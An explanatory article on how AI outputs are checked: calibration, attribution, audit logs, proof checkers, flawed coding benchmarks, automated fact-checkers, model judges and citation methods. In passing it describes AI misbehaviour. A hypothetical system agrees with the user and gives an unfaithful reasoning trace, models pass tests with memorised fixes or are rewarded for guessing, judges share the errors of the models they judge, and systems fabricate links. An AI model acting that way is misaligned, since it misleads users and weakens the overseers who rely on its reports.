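# Verifiability, source attribution, auditability and calibration in AI systems, and the trade-offs among them

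## What the four properties mean and how they differ

Verifiability, source attribution, auditability and calibration help people decide how much to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Verifiability is how well someone other than the system can check whether a claim is correct, and how much effort that takes. Source attribution links a claim to the document, passage or data that supposedly supports it. Auditability is how fully an inspector can later reconstruct what a system did and why. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a system is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

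People tend to ask for all four properties together, under the heading of trustworthy AI, but a system can have any one of them without the others. In an invented example, a guidebook editor asks an AI system when the road bridge at Aldermouth opened. The system answers 1932, links to a page on a local history site, shows its reasoning, logs its searches and gives its confidence as 80%.

### The systems in question

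Most research on these properties concerns language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text is likely to come next. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that the objective of predicting likely text takes no explicit account of whether the text is true. A model working from memory alone may produce "1932" because the year fits the sentence, which leaves the editor with no source document to open.

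In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches the web or an organisation's own files for documents, and the model receives their text as input when it writes its answer. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) caution in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that a standard system of this kind needs a further mechanism to point readers to the documents it used.

Many models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. These intermediate steps can make answers to complex questions more accurate and, in the words of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), indicate how the model "arrived at its answer", though that indication may not be accurate.

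*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents. An agent given the guidebook job might search three archives, choose a year and enter it in the page proofs.

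In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, something gives it a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a validator, which is anything that accepts or rejects an output. A validator can be a program that checks mathematical proofs, a test that software must pass, an entailment model (which judges whether one text follows from another) or a person.

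### Who needs which property

The editor needs verifiability to decide whether to believe the answer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. The definition was meant for claims that AI companies make about their own products, for example on privacy or safety, but it also fits a date. The paper distinguishes this looser sense from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a technical claim holds under certain assumptions. Nobody can prove a bridge's opening date mathematically, but a newspaper from the week of the ceremony would satisfy most people.

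The definition of verifiability should include the effort of checking because that effort varies so much. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* sorts tasks by how the work of checking compares with the work of doing. A finished sudoku takes far less effort to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Once somebody has made an answer key or a good set of software tests, each later check is quick. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for AI research agents that requires independent reviewers to be able to verify claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. With a good link, the editor needs only a minute for a check that might otherwise take an afternoon in the county archive.

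Source attribution also serves the editor. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, call a statement s attributable to a source P if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". This test applies to what an answer means in its context, so a bare "1932" must first become the full statement "The road bridge at Aldermouth opened in 1932". The test allows some inference, so a page that puts the start of work in 1928 and the opening four years later supports the claim. It does not cover the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues treat as something to measure separately.

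The historian who wrote the history page has a different stake in attribution, because a link brings credit and perhaps readers. If the model instead gives the year from what it learned about the page in training, the historian gets neither, even though the editor gets the same answer. Attribution can also mean tracing a model's behaviour back to particular parts of its training data, as Li and colleagues describe. Schreieder and colleagues connect work on this kind of tracing with privacy and copyright.

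Auditability matters most to an investigator after something has gone wrong. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The investigator then wants to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues call the goal accountability, meaning the ability to judge compliance and assign responsibility. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and auditing is the process of doing it.

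A log makes a system auditable only if it records the right details and is protected from later editing. If it records that the agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back, an investigator can tell that a query was made but cannot reconstruct it. If company rules require prior approval for an email and the log has no field for approvals, the investigator cannot determine from the log whether the agent complied. One protection against editing that Nian and colleagues describe is to chain the entries with hashes, short codes computed from the content, so that a change to one entry breaks the links after it.

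The "why" in the definition is harder to satisfy than the "what". Rasheed and colleagues object that ordinary logs show which steps ran but not how the agent got from its evidence to its conclusion. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) asks for an account closer to the methods section of a scientific paper, in which the system states its evidence, its tools, its vetting criteria and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.

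Calibration is for someone who must act under risk. The usual formal statement, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies to neural networks, is that for every confidence level p

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = p) = p.

Suppose correcting a wrong date in the guidebook would cost £500, and phoning the archive, which always settles the date, costs £30 in staff time. At 80% confidence, the expected loss from printing unchecked is 0.2 × £500 = £100, so the editor should call. At 97%, it is £15, so the editor should print. The two options cost the same at 94%. But this calculation works only if the stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If answers given with 97% confidence are right only 85% of the time, the expected loss is actually £75, and the editor should call rather than print.

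### Breaking one property at a time

Suppose the bridge did open in 1932, but the linked page gives only the year work began. Attribution has failed, because nobody who read the page would say that "according to" it the bridge opened in 1932. The log still correctly shows which page the system fetched, and the 80% may still be well calibrated. A reader can still verify the claim from the plaque on the bridge or the newspaper, but with more effort than the link seemed to require. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, measures this kind of failure.

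If the link works but the history site gives 1932 because of a misprint, when the bridge opened in 1934, the attribution is perfect but the claim is false. Li and colleagues note more generally that claims with evidence behind them can still be false. An editor who checks only the cited page will find the wrong year confirmed. Finding the error takes a second, independent record, so verifiability depends on whether one exists. If the newspaper survives only in a single archive abroad, checking takes days. If no other record survives, nobody can establish the date, and the claim is unverifiable even though the citation is as good as before. The error doesn't make the system less calibrated either, since a well-calibrated system is wrong about one in five of the claims it makes with 80% confidence.

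The reasoning trace can misrepresent how the system reached its answer even when nothing is wrong with the answer, the page or the percentage. Suppose the trace starts with work beginning in 1928, adds four years of construction and arrives at an opening in 1932, but the editor had written "it was 1932, wasn't it?" in the question and the system would have agreed with any year. An investigator who relied on the trace would conclude that the system worked the date out from the page, and would miss its tendency to agree with the user, which will produce a wrong date on some other occasion. Marchal and colleagues hold that current traces tend to be plausible explanations for an output already fixed. Researchers say a trace has trace faithfulness when it reflects what determined the answer. The equivalent property for citations is citation faithfulness, which can be missing even when the page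 supports the claim, because the model may have produced the year from memory and attached the page afterwards.

Calibration is the only one of the four properties that a single answer cannot violate. An 80% confidence that the bridge opened in 1932 is compatible with the date being right or wrong, so miscalibration shows only over many answers. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence and 550 are right, including the one about the bridge. The editor then has a correct date, a page that supports it, a faithful trace and a complete log, but the stated confidence overstates the system's reliability by 25 percentage points. If 990 were right instead, the system would be underconfident, and the editor would make phone calls that rarely found a mistake.

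A system can also be calibrated without having any of the other properties, but calibration alone is of little use. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Summary measures such as expected calibration error and the Brier score differ in how they treat discrimination.

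These cases show that the properties are logically independent, but not how often they occur together in real systems or whether work on one damages another.

### How the properties conflict and how they help one another

Some conflicts arise because the properties compete for the same limited resources. Computing power used to compare each sentence with its source is not available for a longer search, and both make the user wait. Human labels are also scarce. An expert can spend an hour judging whether pages support sentences, which a developer needs to measure attribution, or judging whether answers are right, which calibration requires. A bigger budget eases these conflicts, but it does not always shorten the user's wait.

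Training objectives can also conflict with each other, and a bigger budget may not resolve the conflict. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses a test that awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of naming the right year scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. Guessing is better whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise similar one that signals its uncertainty. The test also gives "1932, 80% sure" and "1932, certain" the same mark, so it doesn't reward getting the percentage right. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) treats accuracy and calibration as two goals for training to balance. Rewarding reasoning traces that are easy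 to follow can create a similar problem, because it favours tidy traces, like the one in the bridge example. To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the tests that developers already compete on, so that these no longer penalise an honest "I don't know".

A third kind of conflict arises when readers take a signal that may be sound for its own purpose as evidence of something else. The editor sees a link and, without opening it, becomes more confident in the date, or reads a fluent trace and takes the fluency as evidence that the year is right. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, makes this mistake easier to make. Better engineering might even make the problem worse, if people stop opening links because they are nearly always good.

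The properties can also support one another. A precise citation is often the easiest way to make a claim verifiable. Confidence can guide the search for evidence. Yona and colleagues argue that an agent needs a sense of its own uncertainty to know when to look something up and how to weigh what it finds against its existing knowledge. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) outlines a tool that would trace a claim through its chain of citations and attach a reliability score to every link. The editor had no such warning when the history page contained a misprint.

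Calibration in turn depends on the other properties more than its definition suggests. Measuring how often a system is right at 80% confidence requires knowing which answers were right, so calibration is easier to measure on claims that are easier to verify. If a log stores each stated confidence, someone can make that measurement later, once the outcomes are known. Work on one property can also save as much effort as it takes, even when the properties seem to compete for resources. In response to the objection that explicit records of which evidence supports which claim take too much work to maintain, Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking by hand afterwards can easily take more work than producing the text did. Whether this persuades a developer may depend on who does the checking, since the developer has to maintain the records while much of the saved effort is the reader's.

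## Checking content against proofs, tests and evidence

A person can check one date in an old newspaper, but nobody can read millions of lines of computer-written proof or every code change a company's AI agents make in a week. Developers therefore leave much of the checking to automatic validators. The strictest are proof checkers, which accept an output only if every step follows from fixed rules. Program tests cover only the cases someone thought to try, and fact-checking systems depend on the documents they find. The loosest validator is a language model that judges another model's answer.

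### Proof checkers

A proof checker takes a statement in a formal language and a proof, and checks whether the proof establishes the statement. Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, includes one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean's code, called the kernel, checks the logic for gaps, starting from fundamental axioms.

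For example, a proof can show that the sum of two even numbers is even. A whole number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r. The proof starts with two even numbers, a = r + r and b = s + s, and supplies r + s as the whole number that gives a + b when added to itself. The kernel checks that r + s is a whole number and that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) follows from the rules of addition. If the proof supplied r × s instead, the equation would not follow and the kernel would reject the proof. Each step of a longer proof must likewise rest on an axiom, a rule of logic or a theorem that the kernel has already accepted.

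A proof checker tests whether a proof is valid, regardless of how persuasive it looks. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because, if the model invents a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The length of the proof doesn't matter much either. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean to put the theorem's existing proof into checkable form.

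The kernel is software and can have bugs. Mereja reports that in the summer of 2026 one such bug briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and checking a proof with more than one makes this kind of error much less likely, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

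The formal statement more often causes trouble, because it may not mean what people think it means. Mathematicians can compare the statement of a famous theorem with an accepted version. The groups that checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 certified the statement as well as the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Software seldom has an accepted statement to compare with. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must first write a specification, a formal description of how the application should behave.

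Suppose the guidebook's publisher wants a program to sort the index, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every entry meets this specification, because an empty list counts as sorted, and a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that it does. The publisher also needed to specify that the output contains the same entries as the input. A proof checker can't detect this specification gap, which is the difference between what a specification requires and what its author wanted.

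### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes software, meaning it runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the inputs to the library.

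A fuzz test can show only that the program did not fail on the inputs it received. An input of just 100 bytes can take more than 10^240 different values, so no fuzzer can try them all. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude proved that, for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The kernel of Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, checked the proofs, which run to 180 million lines according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

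The work also turned up bugs that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A fuzzer would rarely try such an input. Claude patched some of the bugs and then proved the corrected code safe, so in those cases the proof does not cover the older version that people may still have installed.

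The project took a few weeks. For comparison, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Claude's project was faster, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proofs show that the code does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's proofs show only that programs finish without certain kinds of failure, so an image decoder that turned every photograph black could pass.

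The guarantee has several other limits, according to EconoTimes. The proofs cover 239 specific entry points in single-threaded programs running on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and they use a model of how Linux behaves. They do not cover bugs that need two threads or are reachable only through another part of the library.

Crashes are also the easiest failures to specify, because a crash is a fault in almost any program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has no logic bugs, someone would have to write down that program's own implicit rules.

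Software that a proof assumes to be correct can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the programmer kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which supports Lean programs as they run and which the proof did not cover.

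Automatic rejection of invalid proofs means that people don't need to read the proof, but somebody still has to read the specification and the list of assumptions and decide whether they describe a program worth having. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* overstates the benefit when it suggests that automatic rejection removes the need for people to review code.

### Program tests

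A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with those the test's author expected. The author does not have to describe correct behaviour in general. A pass shows that the program gave the expected results on those inputs. Tests can pass incorrect code or reject correct code.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of AI coding ability, has had both problems. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix must pass all of a set of hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works.

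OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the model's instructions mentioned only one.

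The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model found hard, and those are more likely to have bad tests. But even if all the unaudited problems were sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the 500. The best models were scoring about 81% at the time, so it was hard to tell further progress from luck with badly written tests.

Some models passed anyway, apparently with the help of memorized material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning trace showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. The auditors found that every leading model they examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI has stopped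 reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

Wrong code that passes its tests is harder to count, because somebody has to notice what the tests missed. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that nearly a third of the tasks in the public training sets the company audited have tests that accept a wrong patch. During reinforcement learning, these tasks reward the model for a bad fix. Snowflake found that removing such tasks or strengthening their tests made the trained models more accurate on problems they had not seen.

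METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the decisions of project maintainers, who decide which code changes to accept. AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the changes for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A maintainer may reject working code because it is clumsy or hard to maintain, so this result does not mean that half the changes were faulty. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work after feedback.

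The coding company Cognition has built a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a change, that is, accept it into the project (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's written criteria, which cover the project's conventions as well as correct behaviour.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails them scores zero however good the rest is. Others test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should find and fix both. A conventional test written from the instructions alone would miss the second bug.

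Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in Cognition's October results, at 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. The new tasks also call for larger changes, so stricter grading explains only part of the drop. Writing criteria of this kind takes a lot of work. More than 20 open-source developers took part, and each spent over 40 hours per task. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project had accepted, partly because the reviews kept finding subtle faults in the accepted fixes. A maintainer's approval is evidence of good code, but maintainers miss faults too.

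### Claim-by-claim fact-checking

An automatic fact-checker compares a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932" with documents, because nobody can run a test on it. The fact-checker splits a text into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, judges whether the evidence entails the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score.

Suppose the editor's AI system writes: "Aldermouth's road bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry. It has five stone arches. The mayor's daughter cut the ribbon." A fact-checker might find the following:

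| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The road bridge at Aldermouth opened in 1932. | A newspaper report of the ceremony from June 1932 | Supported |
| The road bridge at Aldermouth replaced a ferry. | A history page: the ferry made its last crossing the day the bridge opened | Supported |
| The road bridge at Aldermouth has five arches. | A council survey that counts five arches | Supported |
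| The arches of the road bridge at Aldermouth are stone. | The same survey: the arches are concrete | Contradicted |
| The mayor's daughter cut the ribbon at the opening. | Nothing relevant | No evidence |

The evidence supports three of the five claims, so the text scores 60%. If the fact-checker left out the claim with no evidence, the score would be 75%. The higher figure makes sense if the available documents are incomplete, and the lower one if the system should not have made a claim it could not support. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which rule produced it.

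Each step can go wrong. When the system splits the text into claims, it has to replace "it" with the name of the bridge, or the search may return a different bridge. If Aldermouth also has a railway bridge from 1871, a careless search could make the correct date look false. The ferry claim requires some inference because the history page never uses the word "replaced", and careful readers might disagree about whether the page supports the claim. A pass means only that the claim agrees with the evidence the system found, which may itself contain misprints.

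This method became popular with *FActScore* (2023) by Min, Krishna and colleagues, who checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Human checkers found support for only 58% of ChatGPT's claims. An automatic version came within two percentage points of the human scores. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), by Wei, Yang and colleagues, introduced SAFE, in which a language model sends queries to Google Search and reasons about the results. SAFE agreed with paid human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76.

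An error of two points is compatible with an agreement rate of 72% because the first measures the overall share of supported claims and the second measures verdicts on individual claims. Suppose the evidence supports 600 of 1,000 claims, and a fact-checker wrongly rejects 60 of these and wrongly accepts 60 of the other 400. It reports the correct total of 600 supported claims, but 120 of its verdicts are wrong. Such a tool is good for comparing two AI systems but less useful to an editor who wants to know whether a particular claim is supported.

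The share of supported claims also favours short answers, because a system that states one safe fact scores 100%. Wei and colleagues corrected for this by also counting how much an answer provides. If S is the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones and K the number of facts a reader would like, then

precision P = S / (S + N), recall R = min(S / K, 1), and F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

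If the editor wants six facts, the answer about the bridge has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.5 and a combined score of about 0.55. The single sentence "The bridge opened in 1932" has perfect precision but a combined score of only about 0.29.

Later systems are mostly cheaper and faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025), by Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, uses a single model to extract and check all the claims in a text at once, which makes it 6.6 times faster than the earlier method VeriScore. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for rankings of whole AI systems. These figures measure agreement with another automatic method, whose errors VeriFastScore can reproduce.

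Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, as the disagreements over SAFE showed. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues found that about 16% of the examples they examined in fact-checking benchmarks were ambiguous or mislabeled, enough to change which models ranked highest. When an automated fact-checker agrees with people 85% of the time, some of the disagreements may be human errors.

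Splitting a text into claims also discards what the claims mean together. Suppose the ferry sank in 1935, three years after the bridge opened. The sentence "The ferry sank and Aldermouth got its bridge" contains two true claims, but their order wrongly suggests that the ferry sank first. Zheng, Lapata and Pan built a set of such texts for *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025). Existing fact-checkers scored below 65% on a measure of how well they separated the deceptive texts from honest ones, where guessing scores 50%.

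### Model judges

A model judge takes a question and an answer, usually with instructions on what to look for, and scores the answer or picks the better of two. Because it needs no specification, test or document, developers can use it to assess qualities that stricter validators can't, such as whether an explanation is clear. A pass guarantees only that another model rated the answer acceptable.

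AI judges can also recognise good work that nobody anticipated. The software platform GitHub uses one in ReviewBench, a benchmark for AI systems that look for problems in code changes. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026) reports that GitHub first listed known problems in 219 code changes. If a reviewer reports ten problems and six are on the list, its precision is 60%. But the other four may also be real, so an AI judge assesses them. If it accepts two, the adjusted precision rises to 80%.

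GitHub uses the judge for only part of its evaluation. It still compares reviewers mainly by the share of known problems that each one finds, and it bases final decisions about changes to its own product on tests with users. The reference list of known problems also depends partly on AI, because GitHub drew candidates for it from AI models as well as from human reviewers and other tools.

In an early test of language models as judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). But the model judges tended to favor longer answers, and their verdicts could change when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

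The same paper shows that a model judges answers less accurately without a reference answer. In a small trial on mathematics questions, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases. When the researchers first had it solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, it misjudged three. GPT-4 could often solve the problems itself, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. Current models are far better at mathematics, but a wrong answer can still mislead a judge when the question is hard for it.

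A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

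Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a judge accepts all the right ones. If the judge also accepts 20 of the wrong answers, about 2% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it shares many of the model's misconceptions and accepts 60 wrong answers, about 6% are wrong. A second judge could catch most of those 60 if its weaknesses were unrelated to the first judge's, but if it had the same misconceptions, it would accept them all, and the developer would see two judges agreeing on wrong answers.

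### Sure answers to narrow questions

The most reliable validators check the narrowest claims. For a change to an image decoder, a proof can establish that no file under 64 MB will crash the program, and tests can show that a few dozen photographs decode correctly. A maintainer or a model judge has to decide whether the change was a good idea, and either may be wrong.

Strict validators can check more questions when people write down what they want in greater detail. Claude's proofs could start from fuzz tests that programmers had already written, while each FrontierCode task needed a working week from a maintainer. As proofs take less work to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the work of checking software.

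## Attaching sources to claims

Automatic fact-checkers search for evidence after the text is written. Many AI systems now attach a link or a quoted passage to each claim as they answer, so the reader knows where to check it. But if a guidebook editor is checking a date, a link to a page that never existed wastes the editor's time, and a link to a real page that doesn't support the date can put a wrong date in print.

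### Three ways to cite

*Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) distinguishes three ways a language model can cite. It can choose the evidence before it writes, cite as it writes, or add citations to a finished draft.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, built a system that chooses its evidence before writing. Given a question and a set of documents, the model copies out the relevant passages. A program then drops any passage it cannot find in the documents, which removes invented quotations. Next, the model sorts the remaining passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer. It then writes the answer one sentence at a time, and each sentence cites its own group. For the bridge, one group might hold a line from the 1932 newspaper about the opening and a line from the history page about the ferry's last crossing. The model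 would turn these into "The bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry" and cite both lines. The method is slower than writing the answer all at once, because each of the model's steps needs at least one separate call.

A model can cite sources as it writes, using only one call. The prompt contains the question, numbered documents, and an instruction to put a document's number after each claim. The model predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words, so it has to choose each source before writing the rest of the answer.

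A system that cites after drafting can compare the whole draft with the evidence. The retrieval system in *MegaMem* (2026) writes an answer from a few retrieved passages, and a separate module then picks out the documents that directly support it. The module can shorten the list of sources but cannot correct the answer, which is already written. It reduces the average number of documents listed per answer from 5.00 to 2.31. The answers are equally good with or without it, so the module mainly saves readers from opening documents that don't help them.

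Developers used to worry that better attribution would make the writing worse. Aksitov, Chang and Shakeri (2023), in *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that giving a model several retrieved documents instead of one improved attribution but made its replies less fluent. Larger models did better on both. A year later this tradeoff had mostly disappeared, at least in the systems Slobodkin and colleagues tested, which human raters scored between 4.7 and 4.9 out of 5 for fluency.

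### Citing during or after writing

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources during writing with citing them afterwards, on four datasets. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain open questions, with short documents in ALCE and long ones in LongBench-Cite. REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers that need a reference, and FEVER contains short factual claims to verify. Nearly all the methods used the same small Llama model. The table gives the results for the most elaborate method of each type.

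| Dataset | Coverage (during / after) | Correctness (during / after) | Seconds per item (during / after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% / 75% | 21% / 42% | 17.2 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | 65% / 78% | 12% / 12% | 17.5 / 9.7 |
| REASONS | 97% / 99% | 27% / 26% | 9.6 / 6.6 |
| FEVER | 27% / 74% | 94% / 77% | 3.4 / 2.4 |

Each dataset lists the correct sources for each item. Coverage is the share of these sources that appear in the answer. Correctness combines the share of the system's citations that are on the list with the share of listed sources that the system cited. For citing after drafting on ALCE, this second share was 32% and coverage was 75%, although the two sound like the same measure. The paper's definitions do not explain the gap, so the coverage figures are hard to interpret.

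Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after drafting for most high-stakes work, where a reader needs to see many of the relevant sources. They would reserve citing during writing for strict verification of single claims, where a wrong citation does more harm than a missing one. The FEVER results show this trade-off most clearly. Two annotators from a university library also checked 100 answers for each method and dataset. The cited evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added after drafting, compared with 69% of the answers with citations added during writing.

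The timing of the citations may not cause these differences, because the methods differ in other ways. The elaborate method that cites during writing also makes the model reason at length about the evidence, which takes time. When the researchers used plain retrieval, citing during writing was faster on three of the four datasets.

The paper's other main advice is to invest in retrieval. Adding retrieval raised correctness in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was citing after drafting on ALCE, where correctness fell from 88% to 34%, a result the paper does not discuss.

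### Measuring citations

A citation can fail in three ways, whichever method a system uses. The source may not exist, it may exist but not support the claim, or it may support the claim but have played no part in the answer. A program can usually test whether a web page exists by requesting it. A person or an entailment model has to read the source to test whether it supports the claim. Testing whether the answer relied on the source takes experiments on the model that wrote it, because that model can produce the same sentence and citation whether or not it used the source.

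Researchers usually measure support with citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement, and citation recall, the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Suppose the editor's system writes five sentences about the bridge, with six citations:

| Sentence | Cited sources | Fully supported? | Supporting citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | A newspaper report of the opening; a hotel guide that gives no date | Yes | 1 of 2 |
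| It replaced a ferry. | The history page, which describes the ferry's last crossing | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It has five arches. | A council survey that counts five | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Construction took four years and cost £40,000. | The history page, which gives the dates but no cost | No | 1 of 1 |
| The mayor's daughter cut the ribbon. | A biography of the mayor that does not mention the bridge | No | 0 of 1 |

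The sources fully support three of the five sentences, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their sentences, so citation precision is 67%. The sentence about construction doesn't count towards recall because no source supports the cost. Its citation still counts towards precision because the page supports the figure of four years. A rule that gave no credit for partial support would lower precision to 50%, and one that gave the sentence half a point would raise recall to 70%. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat partial support the same way.

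A developer needs to measure both precision and recall because either is easy to raise alone. A system that cites a source for one easily supported sentence in a five-sentence answer and leaves the other four uncited has perfect precision but only 20% recall. A system that attaches every document to every sentence will have high recall, but the reader will have to open dozens of useless links.

### Sources that do not exist

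Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten commercial systems gave when answering a set of research questions. Eight were models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. The researchers requested every address. If one failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. If they found no copy, they counted the address as fabricated.

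By this measure, the systems fabricated 3% to 13% of their links. In total, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, including links to real pages that had since disappeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest fabrication rate, 13.3%, and averaged 113 links per question. OpenAI's research agent fabricated only 3.5%, so long reports with many links do not have to be unreliable. About two-thirds of the OpenAI agent's dead links had once worked, which suggests that it found them in an outdated search index.

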